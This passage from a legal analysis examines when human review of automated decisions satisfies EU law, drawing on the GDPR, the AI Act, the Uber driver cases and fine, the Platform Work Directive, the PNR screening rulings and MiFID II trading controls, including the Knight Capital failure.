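Lender B could also argue that a court should interpret Article 22 in light of its purpose, which is to protect people. The Court of Justice relied on that purpose in SCHUFA to close a gap in protection, whereas Lender B would be asking the court to exclude people from Article 22 and so remove their right under it to human intervention. Its 60 wrongly refused applicants would then have less chance of getting the error corrected because the other 240 had fared better.

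Lender B's good results already count under the GDPR, because testing that keeps errors low is among the safeguards the Court expects when an exception allows full automation. The remaining 60 can then reach a person by requesting human intervention, without anyone having to read the other 9,700 files.

Genuine review of each case can satisfy Article 22 and still fall short of Article 14 of the AI Act. Lender A's officers can reject the system's output, but if nobody looks for anomalies across cases or can halt the system, the lender lacks other abilities that Article 14 requires.

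### The joint guidelines

The EDPB and the European Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact, but no draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The evidence is indirect. The EDPB did not list the guidelines among the documents it adopted at its September plenary, and Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a round-up of EU digital policy published on 3 December, doesn't mention them.

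The guidelines have been slow to appear. The EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting*, a news item from October 2025, reports that the board was already working on them with the Commission's AI Office. In January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS expected them to come out later that year. *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an EU official said in March that work would not wait for pending changes to the legislation and that a draft would go to public consultation within months. In June, Roccia's *A view from Brussels* said only that the draft "could come soon" and that the final version might follow by the end of the year. A final version by then now looks unlikely, because the public would first need time to comment on the draft.

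Most of what is known about the content comes from a conference panel that included Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, the slides by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia, lists five topics: transparency, risk assessment, accountability along the supply chain, bias detection and "AI decision-making". The last is the natural place to explain whether oversight under Article 14 can count as human involvement under Article 22, but the slides give no detail. They list "individual rights vs. system-level governance" as a point of comparison between the laws, so the drafters presumably know about the problem.

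Pažereckaitė said, as Roccia reports, that the guidelines could allow an organisation to cover the GDPR's data protection impact assessment and the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment in a single document. An organisation that needs the AI Act assessment will most likely need the GDPR one as well, but not the other way round. Pažereckaitė also said that meeting the AI Act's transparency requirements can help meet some of the GDPR's accountability requirements. The lender might therefore be able to describe its dashboard, flags and reviewers once, in a document that serves both laws. That document would still have to state which decisions a person considers and which exception covers the rest.

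The guidelines can't change Article 2(7) or bind the Court of Justice, though national authorities would probably follow them. They may also need revision soon after publication because the Digital Omnibus could change Article 22. Pliauškaitė describes the Omnibus as still going through the legislative process.

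## What happened when Uber and other platforms said that people were involved?

Uber told an Amsterdam court that a specialist team had investigated its drivers before it closed their accounts for suspected fraud. The court largely accepted this in 2021. In 2023 an appeal court rejected it for three of the four drivers, because Uber had not shown that the team's review was much more than symbolic. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other kinds of account closure in which, the authority found, no person had taken part. Uber has appealed.

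The Amsterdam rulings give a better idea than SCHUFA of what a company has to prove when it claims that people were involved, because the Amsterdam judges had to examine what employees had done. The Court of Justice did not need to do so in SCHUFA.

### The first rulings

Uber sent four drivers messages saying that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. The drivers could no longer earn money through the app. Three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud. With help from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), the drivers went to court to find out how Uber had reached its decisions.

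Uber answered that software only started the process. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a case summary from an organisation that collects labour information, describes the last step as a unanimous decision by two employees of Uber's operational risk team. Uber also said that a specialised team had first investigated thoroughly, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's account of the rulings. The court largely accepted Uber's account on 11 March 2021. It also held that the automatic allocation of trips did not affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply.

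Drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, did better in a parallel case. Their lawyer, Anton Ekker, told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, to his knowledge, it was the first time a court had found that workers were subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

A month later the Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate another group of drivers within a week, on the ground that software alone had dismissed them. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes the decision as short. It was apparently a default judgment, given when a defendant does not respond to the claim. If so, the judges had no account of human review to assess, and the order is little guide to how much review is enough.

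### Two reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the Uber and Ola cases together on 4 April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, describes the process that Uber put forward, in which software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud and two members of the risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they had to look beyond the software's information for other facts that would confirm or rule out fraud.

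As described, this is a strong form of case-by-case review. It resembles the AI Act's rule for remote biometric identification, under which two people must separately confirm a match. Requiring two people to agree can prevent many mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 drivers, and each reviewer, working independently, recognises half of the errors. Only about 25 drivers would lose their accounts, because both reviewers would have to miss the same error. But if both reviewers just confirm what the software has flagged, all 100 would lose their accounts.

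According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the Uber appeal, the Court of Appeal was not convinced that the work of Uber's risk team in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how the team influenced the decisions about three of the drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent.

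The other driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed the driver in person before the deactivation, and nobody disputed that. The court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible.

Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose member Jacob Turner assisted the drivers, presents the ruling as a rejection of Uber's attempt to rely on "humans in the loop". This is accurate for three drivers, but the court ruled that way because Uber had not given enough evidence that its reviewers in Kraków were meaningfully involved. The reviewers may still have investigated some of these drivers carefully, and the court did not hold that two reviewers are too few or that a review team in another country can never be meaningfully involved.

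### What the finding gave the drivers

The drivers had asked for information under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which gives people the right to learn about the logic behind automated decisions. The Court of Appeal limited this right to decisions that fall under Article 22. The three drivers whose deactivations were solely automated could therefore demand an explanation, but the driver Uber had interviewed could not.

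This gives platforms an incentive to show that staff took part in a decision. A platform that can prove this escapes Article 22 and no longer has to explain its software under Article 15(1)(h), even if the software supplied nearly all of the evidence. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three judgments, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court's narrow reading. The court had relied on the English and French versions of the GDPR, although it accepted that the Dutch wording could cover partly automated decisions. Metikoš argues that the English and French texts can also be read more broadly, and he prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered disclosure in 2020 even though the decision was not solely automated.

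For decisions that did fall under Article 22, the court required the companies to disclose the factors they had considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The court replied that they could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information, so withholding all of it was neither necessary nor proportionate. The Court of Justice ruled similarly two years later in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

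In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order in the case of two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, an entry in an EU agency's database, also records the ruling.

### How the Ola case differed

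The Uber drivers' case about deactivation was mainly about the word "solely", because losing an account obviously affects a driver. In the Ola appeal, drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of trips. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of that case lists among the issues whether such decisions had legal or similarly significant effects. Losing one trip to another driver costs a few euros, but a score that affects every trip can greatly change a driver's income over a year.

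The court largely granted the information requests against both companies, including those about how Uber matched drivers with passengers and set fares. Since it had limited the right to this information to decisions under Article 22, it must have regarded most of these systems as making solely automated decisions with significant effects. This result is broader than the deactivation ruling and harder for platforms to deal with, because Uber could hire more people to investigate fraud but could not have a person consider every trip before offering it to a driver.

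### The Dutch authority's fine

The regulators' case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of a group of Uber drivers that grew to 171. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024 over other parts of the complaint.

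The new decision is dated 17 August 2026, according to Toby Sterling's Reuters report of 21 August, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings, which concern incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If the low ratings persisted, the deactivation became permanent.

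The authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 13, which requires companies to inform people when they collect their data. *Uber fined €825M* (2026), an article on the technology news site IO+, also lists Article 14, but the European Data Protection Board lists only Articles 13 and 22. According to the authority, Uber has since stopped the violations.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the Article 22 finding to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". Neither regulator's summary describes Uber staff working on these decisions. Uber's engineers could presumably have changed the rating threshold or switched the system off at any time, but being able to do so did not count as intervention in a driver's case. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* quotes the authority's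 deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying such decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that a person reviewed such cases before any permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying that few drivers were affected and that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, the other ground. The authority has not published a total. Uber also said that the authority examined policies the company had discontinued years ago (*Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

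The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025; the legal maximum is 4%. Reuters ranks it as the second-largest under the GDPR. No court has yet ruled on the appeal, and such fines are often reduced or overturned after years of litigation.

The appeal may not clarify where a flag for human attention ends and an automatic decision begins, although IO+ expects it to. If the authority is right that nobody took part, there was no human review for the judges to assess. They would have to consider the quality of the review only if Uber first proved that a person had approved the permanent deactivations.

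### Why an interview counted and two reviewers did not

The drivers' cases in the 2023 appeal differed mostly in their evidence. An interview shows that someone dealt with a particular driver, while a protocol shows only what reviewers should do. Similarly, if an applicant sued the lender, an instruction to "examine each file carefully" would help the lender much less than a record of what an officer did with that applicant's file, or examples of refusals that officers overturned.

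An interview also gives the reviewer information that the software doesn't have. Suppose the software flags a driver for a long detour, and the driver explains that the police had closed the road. A reviewer who sees only the route and the fraud score has little basis for rejecting the flag, however much authority they have.

BDK Advokati goes further in concluding that people must have a real opportunity to give their view before the decision. This seems to read Article 22 too broadly. The article guarantees that opportunity when a company lawfully makes a solely automated decision, but the 2018 guidelines do not require an interview for human involvement to be meaningful. An officer who properly checks an applicant's documents without phoning the applicant should still count as meaningfully involved. In fraud cases, however, the facts often depend on the driver's explanation, so a company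 that never asks for one will find it hard to show that its reviewers considered everything relevant.

An Australian case shows that this problem also arises outside the GDPR. Australia passed laws against the unfair deactivation of platform workers in 2024, and its workplace tribunal later ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a delivery rider. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making* reports that the Uber employees who handled the case had focused on the rider's automated customer rating, which had prompted the case by falling below 85%, and had not considered the rider's view.

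The timing of human involvement also matters. By Uber's account, software could immediately suspend a driver for suspected fraud, and a person became involved before any permanent deactivation. The Dutch authority treated the suspension as a decision in its own right because the driver lost income from that moment. A later review could shorten the suspension, but the original decision would still have been automated.

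### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) deals with these problems in more detail than the GDPR. It covers digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and food delivery companies, and its rules on automated management protect self-employed people as well as employees. These rules apply to systems that make or support decisions with significant effects on workers, including decisions about pay and how work is allocated. A platform therefore can't avoid them by having a person confirm what the software proposes.

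The directive requires both system-level oversight and human involvement in individual cases.

| Provision | Decisions covered | What people must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10(1) to (3) | Those that automated systems take or support | Oversee the systems, evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, and correct problems | Continuously, with an evaluation at least every two years |
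| Article 10(5) | Restricting, suspending or terminating an account or contract, or anything equally harmful | Take the decision | Before it takes effect |
| Article 11 | Those that an automated system takes or supports | Explain the decision and review it on request | Afterwards, with a reply to a review request within two weeks |

The platform must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and employ enough people to carry it out. These employees need the competence, training and authority to do the work, including the authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing their job. Training can't replace this protection, because an analyst who understands that a fraud rule is unfair may still hesitate to say so if suspending it would annoy the manager who introduced it.

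If the evaluation finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, or that the system creates a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future. It may have to change the system or stop using it.

Article 10(5) is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it has no exceptions for consent or contractual necessity. If a platform's software detects suspected fraud at 3 a.m., the platform needs a person on duty to decide whether to suspend the driver. The temporary suspensions in the Dutch case would have breached this rule even if a contract had made them necessary.

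The provision does not specify how carefully that person must consider the case. A platform might argue that a clerk who clicks "suspend" without reading the file has taken the decision. The 2023 appeal suggests a good answer to this argument, which is that a person who only confirms the software's choice hasn't really decided anything. Article 22 of the GDPR also still applies to such suspensions.

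Article 11 partly fills the gap that Metikoš identified. When software has supported a decision to suspend or close an account, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, even if a person made the decision. The interviewed Uber driver, who had no right to an explanation in 2023, would receive reasons under this rule. Workers can also discuss a decision with a contact person who has the necessary competence and authority, and can ask the platform to review it. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if that is impossible. Some self-employed workers fall outside Article 11 because they count as business users under another EU law.

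Giving reasons without waiting for a request makes the right to review more useful. According to PPC Land, a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026 found that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know about their right to human intervention.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late August, IO+ reported that they were still doing so. As with the Consumer Credit Directive, drivers in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, so they must rely mainly on the GDPR and existing labour law.

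### Decisions about pay and trips

The directive requires a person to decide on suspensions, but for job offers it relies on oversight, explanations and review on request, because approving every offer would take many more people. Suppose that each day a delivery platform makes two million job offers and flags 200 couriers for possible suspension. At ten minutes per suspension, about five people working seven hours a day could review them all. Approving the job offers at only ten seconds each would take about 794 people.

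This division makes sense for one job offer, but the effects of small decisions can accumulate. In 2026 the Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International brought a collective action against Uber over its use of automated systems to set drivers' pay and allocate trips. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the writ, alleges that Uber takes these decisions without human intervention and that no exception in Article 22 applies. The claim covers people who have driven for Uber since December 2020 in the UK and six EU countries. No court has ruled on these allegations.

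The foundation commissioned the economic consultancy Oxera to estimate the damage. In its preliminary report, Oxera found that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In a British dataset, the share was 66.7% and the average loss was £5,337. The figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and a fall in pay doesn't by itself prove that the decisions were unlawful.

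If the estimates are roughly right, having a person approve each trip would probably not have revealed the loss. A reviewer who saw one fare of €11.40 would have no reason to think it was wrong, but a comparison of drivers' hourly earnings over two years might show the decline clearly. The evaluation under Article 10 could include that comparison, and workers' representatives would have a reason to insist on it. But even a thorough evaluation would not make the platform comply with Article 22 of the GDPR. If the court agrees that pay and trip allocation are solely automated decisions with significant effects, Uber will still need an exception that permits them.

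## Must a person check each match when a system screens a whole population?

A person must check each match before an authority acts on it against someone, but nobody has to check the people the software clears. The EU's Court of Justice has applied this rule to security screening since 2017. Under it, a government can run software over every air passenger and have people individually review only the few who might be stopped, searched or arrested. The Platform Work Directive makes a similar distinction between account suspensions and job offers.

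The arrangement suits air travel because the software flags few passengers and the authorities usually have a day or more to look into them. Many other systems flag too many people, or act too fast, for it to work.

### Three rulings

The rule first appeared in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion 1/15 of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017). The EU had negotiated an agreement under which airlines would send Canada passenger name record (PNR) data, meaning booking details such as the itinerary, contact details and payment method. Canada would automatically analyse the data of everyone flying there from the EU. The European Parliament asked the Court whether the agreement respected fundamental rights.

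The Court objected to several provisions but accepted that Canada could screen everyone. The aim was to find people the authorities did not yet know about, and exempting certain groups or regions would have defeated that aim. The software would apply preset criteria to unverified data, so it was bound to make mistakes. The Court therefore required "an individual re-examination by non-automated means" of any positive result before Canada took a measure that harmed the passenger.

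The draft agreement already prohibited seriously harmful decisions based solely on automated processing, so the Court was partly interpreting its text. The Court had no such clause to rely on in *La Quadrature du Net* (case C-511/18), decided in October 2020. French law allowed the authorities to make telecoms operators analyse their customers' traffic and location data for signs of terrorism. The Court accepted this only while the country faced a serious threat to national security, and only if a court or independent body could review the decision to use it. A person also had to re-examine each positive result before the authorities took an adverse measure, including measures that the target may never notice, such as real-time collection of their data.

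In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), known as *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19), a Belgian human rights organisation challenged Belgium's law implementing the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive. The Court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. Countries may screen everyone who flies into or out of the EU, but they may screen everyone on flights within the EU only when they face a genuine terrorist threat. This limit appears near the top of the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

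The 2022 judgment also gave human review a larger role. Because so many matches are wrong, the Court held that the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends" on people verifying the results properly. If reviewers approved every match without properly checking it, the government would lose much of its justification for the screening.

### From booking to border

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of how the PNR Directive worked in its first two years, describes the process:

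1. Airlines send their booking data to a national Passenger Information Unit, 24 to 48 hours before departure.
2. Software compares the data with databases of wanted people and stolen documents. It can also apply "pre-determined criteria", which are rules describing suspicious travel, such as a last-minute ticket bought with cash for a route that drug traffickers often use.
3. An employee of the unit examines each match and confirms or discards it.
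4. The unit sends confirmed matches to the police, customs or another authority, which decides what to do.

Suppose the software matches a passenger with a fugitive of the same name. A reviewer sees that the passenger is 34 and the fugitive is 61, and discards the match before it reaches the police.

The third step is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, because the unit may not pass on a match until someone has reviewed it. According to the Commission, every participating country had written this duty into its law, and some measures to enforce it were built into the IT systems.

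At the fourth step, the police may not make a decision that seriously affects a passenger based only on the automated result. They must consider the unit's review and, if it conflicts with the software's result, give preference to the review.

### Why most matches are wrong

In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers, and the units passed on 0.11% after review. The rates for 2018 were 0.25% and 0.04%. For every 100,000 passengers, this works out as follows:

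| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 250 | 590 |
| Passed on after review | 40 | 110 |
| Discarded by reviewers | 210 (84%) | 480 (81%) |

The Court said that "at least five out of six" matches were wrong, which fits the 2018 figures better than the 2019 figures.

Individual review is feasible at these volumes. If each review takes ten minutes, about 14 people can check 590 matches in a seven-hour day, while reading all 100,000 bookings would take about 2,380 people. Review is also necessary, because without it the police would have received 480 names that the reviewers thought should not be passed on.

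Better software would reduce this problem but probably not remove it, because the people it is meant to find are rare. In Opinion 1/15, the Court cited 178 arrests among 28 million people who flew between the EU and Canada in a year. Suppose the software had flagged all 178 and wrongly flagged only one in every thousand other travellers. It would still have produced about 28,000 wrong matches, more than 99% of all matches.

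Germany's results were closer to this example than to the EU average. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports 111,588 automated matches in 2019, of which reviewers discarded about 98%, leaving 1,960. It attributes the discarded matches to similar spellings of names and dates of birth that were often missing. Even so, Germany had only about 306 matches a day, which eight people could review at ten minutes per match.

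The discard rate is an imperfect measure of the software's errors. A unit may discard a correct match because the offence is not serious enough for the directive to cover. A confirmed match also does not prove that the reviewer was right. The Commission found that police in some countries gave the units little feedback, so reviewers there may never learn whether the people they referred to the police had done anything wrong.

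### What the reviewers have to do

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that each country must have clear and precise rules for reviewers, and that each unit must set objective criteria for judging a match. Reviewers have to check whether the passenger may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated result is discriminatory. If they find nothing that supports a reasonable suspicion, they must not pass the match on.

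The Court wants uniform practice within each unit, so that a passenger's treatment does not depend on who is on duty. It also requires the unit to document its processing, including the individual reviews, so that others can check whether it was lawful. Uber lacked this kind of evidence in the Amsterdam appeal.

A passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the software work to decide whether to go to court. At that stage, the authorities don't have to reveal the actual criteria. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security.

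System-level oversight continues alongside these reviews. The unit must regularly update its criteria, partly to reduce wrong matches. If reviewers discard 95 of the 100 matches that one rule produces, the unit has good reason to narrow or drop that rule. A data protection officer and the national supervisory authority also monitor whether the processing is lawful.

### Why the software may not change its own criteria

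The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

The Court's main concern was that people might be unable to find out why such a system had flagged someone. Suppose a written rule flags a passenger who paid cash for a last-minute ticket and checked in four suitcases for a two-day trip. The reviewer can examine these facts and may discover that the passenger is taking samples to a trade fair. If the system reports only a risk score of 0.93, the reviewer has nothing to examine. The Court warned that individual review could then become redundant. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, points out that the Court also linked this opacity to the loss of an effective judicial remedy, because passengers can't easily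 challenge a result that nobody can explain.

Self-learning would also undermine system-level oversight, because a data protection officer who had checked the criteria would not know whether the system was still using them.

The judgment is less clear on whether it prohibits a machine-learning model that people train, test and then freeze. Such a model doesn't change by itself, so the Court's wording seems to allow it. But a frozen model can be just as hard to explain, so the Court's argument about opacity applies equally. A unit would face less legal risk if it used machine learning only to look for patterns in old data, and its staff then turned those patterns into written rules.

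### Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive

The Law Enforcement Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/680), not the GDPR, applies when police and similar authorities process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Its Article 11, the counterpart of Article 22 of the GDPR, prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides appropriate safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Article 11 also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion.

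Unlike Article 22, Article 11 has no exception for consent or contracts, which would make little sense in policing. Article 11 also covers legal effects only if they are adverse, so a decision that clears someone will normally fall outside it. The Court made a similar distinction for passengers. Article 22, by contrast, can also apply to a favourable decision, such as the approval of a loan.

Article 11 is weaker than the PNR rules on timing, however, because it allows a legislature to authorise an automated decision and offer human intervention only afterwards. Suppose a country passed a law under which police software screened all travellers, automatically cancelled the travel permit of anyone it matched, and then gave that person the right to see an officer within a week. Article 11 alone might permit this. The Court probably would not, because in *La Quadrature du Net* it required a human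 check before any adverse measure, even though the legislation it was interpreting contained no such rule.

### Where the division breaks down

The Court's approach suggests overseeing the system as a whole for the great majority of people, whom the software clears, and having a person review each case in which it might harm someone. This works only if adverse results are rare. The lender refuses 20% of its applicants, about 34 times the share of passengers that the software flagged in 2019, and would need 238 people to review those refusals.

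A passenger unit could face the same problem if it broadened its criteria. If the software flagged 5% of 100,000 passengers, the 14 reviewers would have about 70 seconds for each match. The Court made no exception for high workloads, so the unit would have to hire more people or narrow its criteria. The duty to review each match therefore limits how broadly an authority can screen.

The division also fails if an adverse result takes effect at once. Passenger units have time to check matches because the data arrive before the flight, but a card payment goes through too quickly for human review. Sometimes the operator can solve this by changing what happens after a match. An automatic border gate that detains a traveller harms them before anyone checks the match, but one that sends them to a staffed desk only delays them. The AI Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification likewise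 prevents a match from taking effect at once.

Nobody reviews the people whom the software wrongly clears. The Court acknowledged that such errors make the system less suitable for its purpose, but it did not require anyone to review individual negative results. The Commission describes a case in which PNR data revealed that three children were travelling alone, and the man waiting for them was a convicted sex offender. If the software had missed that booking, no reviewer would have seen it. A unit can find such errors only at the level of the system, for example by testing its rules on old bookings or checking whether people arrested later had passed through unflagged.

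In other settings, the harm comes from not being matched. If a city uses software to find households that qualify for help with heating costs, a family that the software overlooks gets nothing. Reviewing only the matches would protect the city's budget but not the overlooked families. An organisation that copies the Court's approach should therefore first work out which results are harmful, rather than assume that the matches are.

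Even in passenger screening, people who are cleared suffer some harm. The Court regarded the continuous screening of all air passengers as a serious interference with their privacy, whatever the result. Reviewing a wrong match adds to the intrusion because an official has to study an innocent person's travel details to clear them.

### How far the reasoning reaches

Schröder, in *Effective judicial remedy against the competent supervisory authority*, considers the 2022 judgment particularly important for the use of AI in public administration. Much of the judgment's reasoning would apply there. Any authority that applies preset criteria to unverified data will make mistakes, and if it is looking for something rare, most of its matches may be wrong. People who face a sanction also need to know the reasons for it, whether the authority suspects them of terrorism or of making a false claim.

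But the Court was dealing with continuous surveillance of people whom nobody suspected, and its demands reflected how serious that is. A public authority that checks only the applications people send it could argue that its system is less intrusive. The argument is stronger for minor, easily reversed decisions than for those that take away someone's income.

The three rulings are at most a model for private companies. They concern powers that states exercise or impose by law, and the Court has not extended the duty of prior review to every adverse automated decision a business makes. The lender could follow the Court's division and have credit officers review every refusal in advance, but its automatic approvals could still fall under Article 22.

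## Where does the law accept control of the whole system instead of review of each case?

Legislators accept control of the whole system in securities trading and in routine decisions by public authorities, such as simple tax assessments, but they set demanding conditions. A trading firm must test its software, limit in advance what it can do, and have staff ready to shut it down. A public authority may automate only certain cases, and the person affected must be able to have a human review their case.

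The German and Finnish rules openly permit decisions that no person has considered, provided the system is supervised. These laws don't treat supervision as taking part in each decision, so they are little help to a company that claims supervision through a dashboard keeps its decisions from being solely automated.

### Trading by algorithm

In algorithmic trading, software decides what to buy or sell, or how to split a large order and where to send the parts. It can send hundreds of orders a second. As with card payments, a firm couldn't review each one first even if it hired more people.

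Article 17 of MiFID II (Directive 2014/65/EU), the EU's main law on investment services, requires these firms to have effective controls over their systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) specifies the controls:

| Stage | What the firm must do | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Test the software away from the live market; limit its orders, positions, and number of securities and trading venues | A person chosen by senior management authorises its use |
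| As each order goes out | Automatically block orders with an abnormal price, value or size | Staff set the limits beforehand |
| During trading | Monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds | The trader in charge and independent risk staff |
| In an emergency | Immediately cancel any or all orders not yet executed (the "kill functionality") | Staff whom the compliance department can reach at all times |
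| Every year | Assess the systems and test them under stress | Risk staff write a report, and senior management approves it |

The firm's software checks every order before it reaches the market. People set the limits, which Baum and Laux call involvement in advance. A person reviews an individual order only if the firm wants to send one that the software has blocked. The firm may do this only exceptionally and for that specific trade, after risk staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

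One of the automatic controls limits how many times an algorithm can repeat the same strategy. When the algorithm reaches the set number, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. Trading therefore stops even if nobody notices a problem, and a person has to decide whether to resume it.

The regulation also requires the trader who runs an algorithm to monitor it. Risk staff who don't report to that trader must monitor it too, and be able to challenge the trader, because the trader may be slow to stop an algorithm while it is making money. The yearly stress test must show that the controls still work at twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

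The kill functionality cancels only orders that nobody has yet accepted, so, like the AI Act's stop button, it can't undo what has already happened. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. Without that information, it might have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty program.

A recital to the regulation exempts programs from the testing rules if they only suggest investments and leave a person to place the order by non-automated means. The legislature seems to treat human review and system-level control as alternatives, since a firm must prove more about its software through advance testing if no person handles each order.

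### Why Article 22 rarely applies to trading

Trading is an easy case for system-level oversight partly because most orders aren't decisions about a person. Even a mistaken order to buy 500 shares at €20 doesn't involve evaluating a person or refusing them anything. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore doesn't apply to such orders, and there is no applicant who could ask for human intervention.

That changes when software takes action that directly affects a client. If a broker's system closes a private investor's positions because the account no longer covers the losses, the closure may well be a solely automated decision with a significant effect on the investor.

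As in passenger screening, the trading regulation has software search everything and brings in people once someone is under suspicion. Firms must run automated surveillance for market manipulation, such as placing orders to create a false impression of demand. When the software raises an alert, the firm must cross-check it against other trading. Staff report possible violations to the compliance department, which must assess the information before deciding what to do, for example whether to inform the authorities.

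### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a software error that its staff took about 45 minutes to stop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had breached a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

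The error began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, and no second person checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, so on 1 August the eighth server started running Power Peg, whose stopping mechanism no longer worked. From 212 small customer orders, Knight's system generated over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second.

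From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't display that limit, raised no alarm when Knight exceeded it, and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also wasn't linked to the system that sent the orders, so exceeding the limit didn't stop them.

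People were therefore watching, and they saw early on that something was wrong. But Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC found that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technicians tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

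A person has little time to stop losses like Knight's. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold without owning them. At an even pace, these positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Someone who disconnected the system after one minute would have prevented about 98% of the trades, but only an automatic limit could have kept the position near $2 million. This is a strong argument for combining automatic limits with a person who can disconnect the system, as the EU regulation does.

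Knight had also reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied. But in the review it mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The EU's yearly self-assessment could fail in the same way if a firm treats it as a checklist.

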